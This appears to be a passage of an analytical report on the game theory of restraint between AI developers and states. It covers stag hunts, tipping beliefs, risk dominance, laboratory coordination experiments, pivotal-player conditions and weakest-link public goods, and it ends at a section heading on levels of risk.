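The tipping belief, p*, is the lowest probability of restraint by the rival at which holding back is at least as good as racing. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, restraint gains developer A 1 compared with racing if the rival also holds back and loses it 2 if the rival races, so p* is 2/3. If each developer thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back, both race and each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would get from joint restraint.

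Raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the tipping belief to 1/2. An agreement could do this by promising technology or revenue to any developer that falls behind because it held back. Penalties on a lone racer would have the same effect by lowering T from 3 to 2.

The benefit of joint restraint over joint racing, R − P, does not appear in the formula. If joint restraint became worth 104 and racing alone 103, the tipping belief would still be 2/3. Persuading developers that joint restraint would be very valuable therefore doesn't help if a lone racer would get nearly all of the same benefit.

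### Risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. Joint restraint is payoff-dominant because it is better for everyone. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to race or hold back. Racing is therefore risk-dominant when the tipping belief is above 1/2, and holding back is risk-dominant when it is below.

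A danger can be large enough to make joint restraint stable but too small to make it risk-dominant. In RAND's model of two countries developing AGI, the tipping belief equals a country's average gain from racing against a restrained rival, divided by the shared cost K. When that gain is 2, the game is a stag hunt once K exceeds 2, but restraint is risk-dominant only once K exceeds 4. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with standard settings and equally capable states, joint restraint becomes stable when the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence is about 1.59 times the value of a safe win, but risk-dominant only at about 2.9 times.

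The theory of global games explains why risk dominance can matter even to developers who know a good deal about one another. Under the theory, they can still have reason to treat a rival's decision as a coin toss.

### How a small doubt spreads

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that small errors in players' private estimates of the payoffs can lead them to the risk-dominant outcome. Suppose R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, as above, but T, the payoff from racing alone, is uncertain. Each developer privately estimates T with a very small error and has no other evidence about it.

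A developer whose estimate is above 4 believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer whose estimate is just below 4 has almost nothing to gain from matching a rival's restraint, so it will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. But it knows that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher than its own as lower, so there is a nearly even chance that the rival's estimate is above 4, in which case the rival will race. The developer therefore can't be certain enough of its rival's restraint to hold back, and it races too.

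A developer with a slightly lower estimate then faces the same choice. Everyone with a higher estimate races, and its rival has an even chance of being one of them, so it can be at most 50 per cent confident that the rival will show restraint. Its tipping belief is still well above 1/2, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates until T = 2, where, with these payoffs, a developer needs no more than 50 per cent confidence. Every developer whose estimate is above 2 therefore races.

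Suppose T is really 3 and nobody's estimate is off by more than 0.01. Both developers know they are in a stag hunt, and each knows that the other knows. They still race, because at some depth A cannot rule out that B thinks that A thinks, and so on, that the game might be a prisoner's dilemma. If both instead relied on one published figure, and each knew that the other relied on it, this chain of doubt could not begin, and mutual restraint and mutual racing would both remain equilibria. This is a reason to want assessments of AI risk to be joint and public as well as accurate.

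Doubt can also favour restraint. If a developer would hold back even alone under some conditions, because the danger is so great that S exceeds P, the same reasoning extends from those conditions to every case where the tipping belief is below 1/2.

Few people reason through a hundred steps of this kind, but shallow reasoning leads to the same result. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling use a model in which the simplest strategic thinkers expect the other player to choose at random, those one level up expect to face one of the simplest, and so on. The risk-dominant action is by definition the best response to a random choice, so the simplest thinkers choose it. Without communication, everyone at the higher levels chooses it too.

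### Doubt about motives

Carlsson and van Damme's players are unsure of facts that concern them both, whereas states are often unsure of each other's motives. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), studied two states that each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each state almost certainly likes it best when neither arms, but there is a small probability that it prefers to arm whatever the other does. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which this small probability makes an arms race the only equilibrium.

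A simplified example shows how a few aggressive states can lead everyone to race. Suppose that 5 per cent of possible rivals always race, and that the tipping beliefs of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer whose tipping belief is above 0.95 is not confident enough to hold back, so it races. The share expected to race rises to nearly 10 per cent, so developers with tipping beliefs above about 0.9 race too, and this continues until everyone races. If nobody's tipping belief were above 0.9, the 5 per cent would not lead anyone else to race. The outcome therefore depends less on how many developers always race than on whether some of the others have very high tipping beliefs.

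Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk can help, even if it binds neither side. If aggressive states are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the two sides exchange messages before deciding whether to arm, and the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

Political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines a trustworthy state as one that prefers to return the other side's cooperation, as in a stag hunt, and an untrustworthy state as one that prefers to exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is how likely a state thinks it is that the other side is trustworthy. An untrustworthy state races in any case, so a trustworthy one can hold back only if its trust is at least as high as its tipping belief, the lowest chance of the other side holding back that makes restraint worthwhile. If two trustworthy states both have less trust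 than that, they race against each other even though both would have kept an agreement.

Kydd's remedy is reassurance through costly signals, which are concessions too large for an untrustworthy state to make just to deceive, but small enough for a trustworthy one to risk. Suppose that two developers each think the other equally likely to be trustworthy (T = 3) or untrustworthy (T = 5), with the other payoffs as before. If there is a single decision, a trustworthy developer races, because it puts the chance that the other is trustworthy at 1/2, below its tipping belief of 2/3. Now suppose the decision is split into two steps, with 60 per cent of the stakes in the first and 40 per cent in the second, and each side holds back in the second step only if both did so in the first.

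A trustworthy developer now expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding back in the first step and 2.3 from racing, so it holds back. An untrustworthy one expects 2.9 from racing at once and 2.6 from pretending to be trustworthy and racing later, so it races and reveals that it is untrustworthy. Two trustworthy developers can therefore recognise each other after the first step and hold back for the rest of the game. With these payoffs, this works only if the first step carries between half and two thirds of the stakes. Below that range, an untrustworthy developer would gain by pretending. A trustworthy one would be too afraid to hold back in the first step if it carried more than two thirds.

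Kydd used this reasoning to explain how the Cold War ended. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, such as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the unilateral troop cuts he announced in 1988, went further than an expansionist Soviet Union would have gone. By the same test, Anthropic's six-week training delay is weak reassurance, because a company that planned to race later could also accept it.

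### Five ways to make restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, applied the calculation behind the tipping belief to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They found five factors that make restraint easier, one belief and four payoffs. Jervis had identified the same five for arms races.

| Factor | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
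| High trust | p rises | Companies open their work to oversight |
| Shared upside | R rises | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | S rises | Customers pay more for a safe system even if rivals cut corners |
| Low advantage | T falls | A regulator fines a company that cuts corners alone |
| Shared downside | P falls | Courts hold every careless company liable |

Raising R or S by one point, or lowering T or P by one point, lowers the tipping belief to 1/2.

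Some measures affect more than one payoff, and the effects can cancel out. For example, warnings of catastrophe lower P, the payoff when everyone races, which makes restraint easier. But they also lower S, the payoff from holding back alone, because a company that holds back is exposed to the same catastrophe. If both fall equally, P − S does not change, and the warning helps only by lowering T, the payoff from racing alone. To do that, it has to convince developers that even one racer is dangerous, including to itself. A warning that only a crowded race is dangerous lowers P without lowering S or T.

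The factors also affect one another. Askell and colleagues point out that the more a company gains from joint restraint, the more reason its rivals have to trust it to show restraint. Likewise, a cautious company may lose trust in a competitor that sees little danger in racing.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas by paying students to play stag hunts. The choices have neutral labels such as A and B, with no mention of weapons or AI. Here, "holding back" means the choice that pays best if both players make it, and "racing" means the one with the safer payoff.

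*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reported the first such experiment. The game had R = 1000, T = P = 800 and S = 0, which gives a tipping belief of 0.8. Students played 22 rounds and met each of the other players twice. Without communication, no pair achieved joint restraint in the last 11 rounds.

In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) tested whether the size of the incentive matters when the tipping belief is held fixed. They used three games with R = 45, S = 0 and a tipping belief of 0.8. T and P were 42 and 12 in the first game, 40 and 20 in the second, and 35 and 40 in the third. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to race or show restraint expects to earn 4.5, 7.5 and 15 more by racing, respectively. For each game, 64 students in groups of eight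 played 75 rounds. The larger the incentive, the more strongly students responded to what they expected of others, and the more often they ended up racing.

Racing also becomes safer across the three games as the incentive grows, because its payoff varies by 30 points in the first, depending on what the other player does, but by only 5 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* tested the effects of incentive and risk separately. A larger incentive had no effect on how often students chose each option when the relative spread of the two options' payoffs stayed constant, but behaviour changed sharply when that relative spread changed and the incentive did not.

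*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) provides the broadest evidence on what predicts restraint. It pools data on 970 participants in eight earlier experiments, all without communication. Players generally held back more often when the tipping belief was lower, and the relationship grew stronger with experience. But even among groups for which holding back was not risk-dominant, the share of players holding back in the eighth round ranged from none to all.

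Most of the earlier games had similar tipping beliefs, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran an experiment with a wider range. Students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. R was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S varied. The table gives the percentage of the 70 students in the main version who held back in the last round, with the tipping belief in brackets.

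| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 25** | 97 (0.24) | 96 (0.32) | 91 (0.38) | 57 (0.43) |
| **T = 45** | 96 (0.31) | 80 (0.40) | 40 (0.47) | 19 (0.53) |
| **T = 65** | 84 (0.44) | 36 (0.55) | 20 (0.62) | 10 (0.67) |
| **T = 85** | 50 (0.80) | 21 (0.86) | 11 (0.89) | 9 (0.91) |

In every cell of the table, joint restraint is worth 90 and joint racing 60, yet the share of players who held back ranged from 9 to 97 per cent. The share was 10 per cent where the tipping belief was 2/3, as it is in the matrix with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Throughout the table, more players held back when T (the payoff from racing alone) was lower or S (the payoff from holding back alone) was higher, as the formula implies.

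The tipping belief does not fully explain the students' choices, however. Half of them held back when T was 85 and S was 40, although that required 80 per cent confidence. A student who held back alone in that game lost only 20 points compared with racing. Restraint also varied between groups playing the same game. When T was 25 and S was 10, it rose above 90 per cent in one group and fell below 20 per cent in another.

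Playing many games at once probably discouraged restraint. When other students played only one game, with a tipping belief of 0.62, far more of them chose restraint than in the table's results for the same game, and their share grew with experience.

To explain the failures, Dal Bó and colleagues stress strategic uncertainty, that is, doubt about what the other player will do. They also tested whether the cause was students' dislike of risk by paying some of them in chances of winning a fixed prize, which should make a player indifferent to risk. By the last round, these students' behaviour did not differ significantly from that of the others in any of the 16 games.

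### Whether promises help

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the simplest remedy for players' doubts about each other, stating what they intend to do, should achieve nothing in many stag hunts. His example has R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. A player who holds back wants the other to hold back too, because it then gets 9 instead of 0. But a player who races also wants the other to hold back, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. Both have reason to promise restraint, so a promise doesn't show whether the player making it will hold back.

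The objection applies whenever T is above P. This is true in the matrix with 4, 3, 2 and 0, and probably in AI, where any developer gains if its rivals slow down. Even a developer that would honour an agreement if it trusted its rivals, but has decided out of fear to race, benefits if they believe its promise. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. The argument helped change Harsanyi's mind, and by 1995 he favoured using risk dominance alone, as Charness recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000).

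The economist Joseph Farrell replied that Aumann is right about a player who chooses an action before choosing a message, but that a player who speaks first and expects to be believed does best to keep the promise.

In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, joint restraint rose from 0 to 53 per cent of pairs when one player could announce an intention, and to 90 per cent when both could. But Aumann's objection does not apply to their game, where T equals P, because a player who intends to race earns the same whatever the other does and has no reason to lie.

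In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) compared that game with one to which the objection does apply, with R = 1000, T = 900, P = 700 and S = 0. At the University of Manchester, 160 students each played one of the games for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In half the sessions, both players announced their intended moves before playing.

| | Cooper's game (T = P) | Second game (T above P) |
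|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Joint restraint with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who held back after saying they would | 87% | 45% |

Students promised restraint about equally often in the two games, but in the second game they broke most of those promises. Messages in that game also increased the share of pairs in which one player held back while the other raced, from 27 per cent to 47 per cent. A player who believes an unreliable promise can therefore end up worse off than if no message had been sent.

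Promises worked much better in Charness's own experiment, with 252 students in Barcelona. T was above P in all his stag hunts, and only one player in each pair sent a message, in writing. Pairs achieved joint restraint 16 per cent of the time without messages and 86 per cent of the time when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action. The latter rate hardly changed between games with tipping beliefs of 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8, and it was 84 per cent with Clark and colleagues' second set of payoffs.

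Charness also tested Farrell's point about order by having some senders choose an action before writing the message. Joint restraint fell to 38 per cent. Of the six groups that played this way, two almost always held back, two soon began to race almost every time and two remained mixed.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, to check whether students simply felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised restraint 79 per cent of the time and kept the promise about one time in ten. Written promises are evidently a useful guide to behaviour in a stag hunt but a very poor one in a prisoner's dilemma. How much a developer's promise reassures its rivals therefore depends on whether they believe that developer gains more from joint restraint than from racing while others hold back (R above T).

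Nobody has fully explained why Charness's students kept their promises and Clark and colleagues' students did not. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that handwriting may be more credible than a computer message, or that students in the two cities may have expected different things of one another. Ellingsen and Östling report another study in which one-way messages also produced more joint restraint than two-way ones, at 52 per cent against 34 per cent. In groups of more than two, however, messages seem to work only if everyone sends one and everyone sees them all.

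Ellingsen and Östling think messages work by reassurance. A player who doubts that the other will see the point of holding back doubts it less after hearing the other propose it. In their model, where players tell the truth if lying gains them nothing, a message produces joint restraint as long as both players think at least two steps ahead.

Taken literally, Aumann's objection is wrong, because promises did change behaviour when T was above P. But in those games, promises were less reliable when both sides spoke or when the speaker had already chosen what to do. AI developers are often in the second situation. A company that has bought its chips and scheduled its next training run before it calls for restraint resembles the senders who chose before speaking, and its rivals have reason to discount what it says.

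### From students to states

These experiments are better evidence about which changes make restraint more likely than about how often governments or companies would hold back. The students earned only about $10 in Charness's experiment, £8 in Clark and colleagues', and $34 at Brown. They also knew every payoff exactly, whereas states and companies disagree about what the payoffs are. The percentages also vary too much to apply to another setting. With the same payoffs, the rate of joint restraint with messages was 18.5 per cent in Manchester and 84 per cent in Barcelona.

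Behaviour can also depend on who is playing. Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) reports an experiment in which Benjamin Brooks, Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey had men in India play a stag hunt repeatedly. High-caste men were significantly less likely than low-caste men to reach the better equilibrium. They were also 29 percentage points less likely to keep trying to cooperate after doing so alone. If status explains this difference among villagers, it may well also affect governments that fear looking weak, but a payoff matrix measured in money would omit that effect.

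Some features of the laboratory probably make cooperation look harder than it is for AI developers. Most of the experiments matched strangers anonymously and often changed partners, whereas the few leading AI companies know one another and will meet again. Charness notes that reputation may help people coordinate outside the laboratory. The pooled data support him, since among games with a tipping belief of 0.8, players held back more often in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

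Low stakes and repeated rounds also make cooperation look easier than it may be between states. A student who held back alone lost a few points and could try again in the next round, so a group could learn to trust by trial and error. A state that held back alone while its rival built superintelligence might have no later round in which to use what it learned.

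## How many developers and states must hold back

A developer with one rival has to judge how likely that rival is to hold back, while a developer with several has to judge how likely its own restraint is to decide whether enough developers hold back.

### The chance of being pivotal

As before, k of the n players must hold back, which costs each of them c, and avoiding the disaster is worth b to everyone. Suppose developer A thinks that each of the other n − 1 players will hold back with probability x, and that they decide independently. A is pivotal if exactly k − 1 of them hold back, which has the probability

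q = C(n − 1, k − 1) × x^(k − 1) × (1 − x)^(n − k).

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 players from n − 1. The other two factors are the chance that those players hold back and the chance that the rest race. Restraint costs A the amount c for certain and gains it b with probability q, so A does better to hold back if

q × b > c.

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, derive the same condition for a large population whose members copy one another.

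Suppose c is 0.1 and b is 0.6, both as fractions of everything A has. For example, b is 0.6 if a disaster would destroy 80 per cent of what A has and joint restraint makes that disaster 75 percentage points less likely. With these values, A holds back if q is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. If there are two developers and both must hold back, q equals x, so the tipping belief is 1/6 and cooperation looks easy.

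Suppose there are five developers and four must hold back, so q = 4x³(1 − x). If A thinks each of the others is 30 per cent likely to hold back, it has only an 8 per cent chance of being pivotal, so it races. The others reason in the same way, and x falls until everyone races. This happens whenever x starts below about 0.41. Above that point, A is pivotal often enough that it does better by holding back, and x rises until it reaches about 0.95. Beyond that, the others are so likely to avert the disaster without A that A would rather race.

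If all five must hold back, nobody can leave the work to others, but the tipping belief rises to about 0.64. If all ten of ten must, it is about 0.82. The same calculation for five developers and every value of k gives:

| Developers who must hold back | Restraint unravels if x is below | x settles at | Chance that enough hold back once x has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | never | 0.36 | 89% |
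| 2 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 93% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.64 | 1 | 100% |

A stricter requirement makes restraint harder to start but more dependable once it exists. Santos and Pacheco's model has this property too.

The high tipping beliefs for large groups come partly from the assumption that developers decide independently. When all ten must hold back, A needs only a 1/6 chance that the other nine all do so, but if they decide independently, A must be 82 per cent confident in each of them to reach that chance. If the nine would all follow the same leader or the same law, a 1/6 chance that they hold back together would be enough, however many there were. For example, if five of the ten are American and five are Chinese, and each government can bind its own five, there are only two players. Each needs to be only 17 per cent confident that the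 other will hold back, provided that governments weigh the loss from holding back against the disaster as the developers do.

Large numbers cause a different problem when only some of the players must hold back. If 80 of 100 players must do so, each player's chance of being pivotal is never more than about 10 per cent, whatever x is. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.6, restraint therefore cannot last if players are guessing who will hold back. An agreement that names 80 of them would change this, because each of the 80 would know that the plan fails unless it holds back. Treaties that enter into force only after a set number of ratifications work similarly. The named players still have to accept that the other 20 will enjoy the same safety without holding back.

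### Weakest link, sum and best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that individual contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. On an island where each landowner builds a section of the sea wall, flood protection depends on the lowest section, an example of the weakest-link rule. When several missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit protects the whole city, so the outcome depends on the best shot. Economists had mostly studied a third rule, the sum, under which only the total contribution matters.

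The participation threshold k is n under the weakest-link rule and 1 under the best-shot rule. Under the sum rule, it can lie anywhere between 1 and n.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, applies all three rules to AI. It treats unsafe development as a weakest-link problem, since a dangerous system built anywhere could threaten everyone. It treats shared standards for safety assessment as a total-effort problem and breakthroughs in safety research as a best-shot problem. No single rule covers all of AI safety, so k depends on which danger a pact is meant to prevent.

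For loss of control, the natural starting point is a weakest-link model, in which every developer able to cross the danger threshold must hold back because any that crosses it carelessly will cause a catastrophe. But a careless developer may only risk a catastrophe. Suppose that five racing developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing one. The probability that at least one of them does is about 41 per cent. The first developer to stop lowers that probability by 6.6 percentage points, and the last to stop lowers it by 10.

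Each developer's restraint then does some good whatever the others do, so the sum rule describes the situation better. The game is a stag hunt only if holding back costs between 6.6 and 10 per cent of what the catastrophe would destroy. Below that range each developer holds back whatever the others do, and above it each races. If each racer instead had a 50 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the range would be about 3 to 50 per cent. As a single racer becomes more dangerous, the game becomes more like the weakest link, and each developer's restraint depends more on confidence in all the others.

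Preventing misuse depends partly on the weakest link and partly on the sum of developers' efforts. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will look for the least guarded model that is good enough. If one developer publishes such a model for anyone to download, other companies' safeguards will not stop that criminal. The model need not be the most advanced, so more developers count as players than for loss of control. But harm from misuse usually comes in many separate incidents, and each additional developer that guards its models well may prevent some of them. A developer also gives up less by guarding or delaying a release than by stopping development, so c is smaller.

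Safety research comes closest to the best-shot case, since one laboratory that finds a reliable way to control advanced AI and publishes it could make everyone safer. Blomquist and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating resources on the main technical problems and making sure solutions can spread worldwide. But each developer would rather another did the work, as in chicken. A large developer may still do it alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might be such members for some aspects of AI safety.

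However, a discovery protects nobody until developers use it. If the method slows an AI system down or raises its price, each developer must decide whether to adopt it, and safety again depends on the weakest link. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, Blomquist and colleagues note that interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, could improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. Publishing such work might therefore help a rival develop AI faster, so a state that fears its rivals more than it fears AI has a reason to keep the work secret.

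Standards have a similar weak point. Blomquist and colleagues compare them with the rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part. They warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Adding one more cautious country does little if a careless developer can leave that country.

The number of players that matter also depends on who can build dangerous systems. Blomquist and colleagues describe the ability to develop advanced AI as concentrated in a few states and companies, so cooperation on safety depends on a few decision-makers. They list computing infrastructure among the resources that owners can withhold from others and that two users cannot fully share. Scientific knowledge, by contrast, spreads once someone publishes it. As long as a developer needs a very large data centre to reach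 the danger threshold, only those with access to one count towards n for loss of control.

With c = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the effect on a weakest-link game is large:

| Players, all of whom must hold back | Tipping belief about each other player |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.91 |

Concentrated computing power makes restraint easier, but this advantage may be temporary. More efficient training methods would let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, and anyone who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it. A pact that at first needed only three developers could need ten a few years later.

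States without advanced developers have little to hold back, although a catastrophe would harm them too. Blomquist and colleagues note that many of these states worry that safety rules would slow their access to AI. They also warn that calling AI safety a global public good may blur the responsibility of the leading companies and states. A leading developer that sees itself as one of hundreds of contributors will underestimate q in the pivotal-player condition and may stop holding back.

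### Restraint that spreads by imitation

In the models so far, each player calculates its chance of being pivotal. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) assumes much less. Its players are AI researchers who either follow a set of ethical norms or ignore them, and who change their behaviour by copying people who do better. The paper examines when voluntary guidelines could work. An earlier survey had counted 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, and at least one study had found that such codes had almost no effect on what technology professionals did.

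The model divides a population of 100 into groups, such as laboratories or university departments. Each member starts with an endowment, set here at 1. Following the norms costs a fraction c of it. If the share of members who follow them reaches a set level, the group is safe. Otherwise its members face a probable loss. LaCroix and Mohseni multiply the perceived probability of that loss by its perceived size, and the product plays the part of b:

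| | Enough members follow the norms | Too few follow them |
|---|---|---|
| **Member who follows them** | 1 − c | 1 − b − c |
| **Member who ignores them** | 1 | 1 − b |

Each of these payoffs equals the corresponding payoff in the first section's threshold game plus 1 − b. As in that game, a member gains from cooperating only if it is pivotal.

At each step the model picks two people at random and compares the average payoffs of their strategies. The first copies the second with probability

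1/(1 + exp(5 × (own payoff − other's payoff))).

This probability is 50 per cent if the two strategies do equally well, about 62 per cent if the other person's strategy earns 0.1 more, and about 38 per cent if it earns 0.1 less. People therefore usually move towards the better strategy but sometimes away from it. A small rate of random change represents experiments and mistakes.

The pivotal-player condition determines what happens in the model even though nobody in it knows about pivotal players. Santos and Pacheco show why in their earlier model, which has almost the same payoffs. When random groups form in a large population, the average payoff of cooperators exceeds that of defectors by q × b − c. Cooperators' groups succeed slightly more often because each cooperator adds one to the count. If that advantage is worth more than the cost of cooperating, others copy them. Both models build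 on *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos, Skyrms and a colleague, 2008), which studies a stag hunt that can succeed without all the hunters taking part.

When b is small, universal defection is the only stable state. As b rises past a critical value, a second stable state appears, in which some people follow the norms and others don't. An unstable tipping point, like the 0.41 in the example above, separates the two states. LaCroix and Mohseni call the small-b case a prisoner's dilemma, although it does not exactly fit the usual definition, because a pivotal member would still gain by cooperating. In rare cases, universal cooperation is the only stable state.

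A second stable state does not guarantee cooperation. LaCroix and Mohseni also calculate how much time the population spends in each state over the long run, as mistakes and experiments push it between them. Near the critical value, the mixed state is stable, but the population rarely reaches it or stays there. It spends most of its time there only when the expected loss is large enough relative to the cost.

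Group size changes how large the loss has to be. For a group of one, which is always pivotal, it is enough that b exceeds c. In larger groups the loss must exceed the cost by a widening margin. With c = 0.1 and a rule that half the group must cooperate, rounded up, the pivotal-player condition gives these minimum values:

| Group size | Members who must cooperate | Smallest b at which cooperation can persist |
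|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.25 |

A group of 100 would need a loss above 1, which is more than a member has, so at this cost even the certainty of losing everything would not sustain cooperation by imitation. At a cost of 0.01, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large, and cooperation could persist in all five groups.

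Based on their simulations, LaCroix and Mohseni recommend keeping the cost of cooperating low, making sure that people appreciate the risk, and starting with small groups. They also recommend letting people choose whether to join, so that willing cooperators can find one another. They advise against bundling many demands into one document. Perceived risk affects cooperation so strongly in their model that they think overstating the risk may do less harm than understating it, but the model leaves out what happens to trust when people discover the exaggeration. Experiments that vary the risk directly are better evidence of how people respond to it.

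The findings on cost and risk follow directly from q × b > c. Larger groups generally weaken the pull towards cooperation when group size changes by more than a member or two, but adding one member can strengthen it, contrary to LaCroix and Mohseni's claim that larger groups always weaken it. Under a rule of at least half, for example, a group of four needs two cooperators and a group of five needs three. If 60 per cent of the population cooperates, a member is pivotal 29 per cent of the time in the group of four and 35 per cent in the group of five.

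A group can also grow while k stays the same. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) worked out when the expected number of contributors rises or falls as groups get larger. In the running example, suppose four developers must hold back and the group grows from five developers to ten. The share who hold back in the settled state falls from 95 to about 50 per cent, while the expected number rises slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0. The starting barrier falls from 0.41 to 0.19. But the chance that at least four hold back also falls, from 98 to 82 per cent, because it is less certain who will hold back.

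Santos and Pacheco found that mistakes, meaning random changes of behaviour, can help cooperation. They simulated a population of 50, with groups of six in which three had to cooperate. When the risk of loss was high, random changes pushed the population past the tipping point, and cooperators were in the majority most of the time, however many there were at the start. This offers little reassurance about loss of control, because a handful of developers cannot go through many rounds of failure while they wait for enough of them to hold back by chance.

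Both papers recommend smaller agreements over global ones, and Santos and Pacheco apply the idea to climate summits. The recommendation depends on the models' assumption that each group faces its own disaster, so a group of five that cooperates is safe even if every other group fails. Loss of control would not be confined to one group, so five careful AI developers are not safe if a sixth can build a system that escapes everyone's control. When all ten developers must hold back, dividing them into two groups of five makes no difference, because both groups must still succeed. Small agreements do help against local dangers, such as the failure of one country's infrastructure, and they are enough to prevent loss of control if they include everyone capable of causing it.

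LaCroix and Mohseni's own example shows how hard it is to apply their model to states instead of researchers. They imagine an adviser drafting recommendations on AI ethics for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which has 193 member states and 11 associate members. Ratifying counts as cooperation. They admit that this membership is neither small nor decentralised, and suggest a general framework that each state could fill in for itself. All 193 member states adopted UNESCO's recommendation in November 2021. Because the text was not binding, adoption demanded little of them and is almost no evidence of whether they would accept a limit on AI that required real sacrifices.

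### Minimum effort in large and small groups

Laboratory experiments model the weakest link with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses a level of effort from 1 to 7 and pays for it, but everyone's reward depends on the lowest level anyone chooses. In the original design, the game has seven equilibria, one for each level, and everybody prefers the higher ones (Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote 2004). If effort stands for restraint, the game is a stag hunt in which players can hold back to different degrees, and any restraint beyond that of the least restrained player is wasted.

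*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment. In the main version, each extra level of effort cost a player 10 cents, and each extra level of the group's lowest effort earned everyone 20 cents. A player earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose level 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose level 1. A player who chose level 7 while somebody else chose level 1 earned only $0.10.

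In groups of 14 to 16 students, few players began at the lowest effort level, but at least one always chose a level well below the top. The others saw the minimum and lowered their own effort. Within a few rounds the minimum in every group had fallen to 1, and it stayed there. When the same two students played together repeatedly, most pairs worked their way up to 7.

The difference fits the pivotal-player condition. If the choice is only between 7 and 1, a player who chooses 7 gains 60 cents if all the others do so and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore requires at least an even chance that everyone else will too, which means 50 per cent confidence in one partner in a pair, but about 95 per cent confidence in each of the other 14 players in a group of 15. The payoffs are the same in both group sizes and nobody gains by exploiting the others, so greed cannot explain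 the collapse.

Fixed pairs had another advantage, because one player could raise its effort to show the other what was possible, and the other could respond in the next round. In a large group, one player's extra effort did not change the minimum, and the others did not notice it because they learned only the minimum.

The economist Roberto Weber tested a way around this problem in a 2006 article on managing growth in large groups. He started with pairs, let them establish a high minimum effort, and then slowly added players until the groups had 12 members. Groups that started with 12 fell to the lowest effort, as in the earlier experiment. Some, but not all, of the groups that grew slowly kept a higher minimum at full size when newcomers had seen the group's record before joining. When newcomers didn't know the record, coordination failed as the groups grew.

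Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar path in nuclear, aviation and food safety, where national or regional rules came first, often after accidents, and international standards followed. They propose that national and regional safety frameworks for AI could likewise serve as building blocks for international standards.

Weber's pairs, however, earned the full reward for coordinating before anyone else joined. Two AI companies that hold back while eight others race make the full sacrifice and may get no extra safety. A growing pact must therefore either benefit its first members immediately, such as through shared safety research or preferential access to chips, or begin with the developers furthest ahead. If the others are some way behind, the leaders' restraint delays the danger even before anyone else joins, and the others have time to see whether the leaders keep their word.

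## How the size of the risk and doubt about it change cooperation

In the games so far, the players knew how much restraint would prevent the disaster and what avoiding it was worth to each of them (b). In laboratory experiments, mostly about climate change, researchers have varied the size of the risk and left players unsure how much restraint was needed or how bad the disaster would be.

### Three levels of risk

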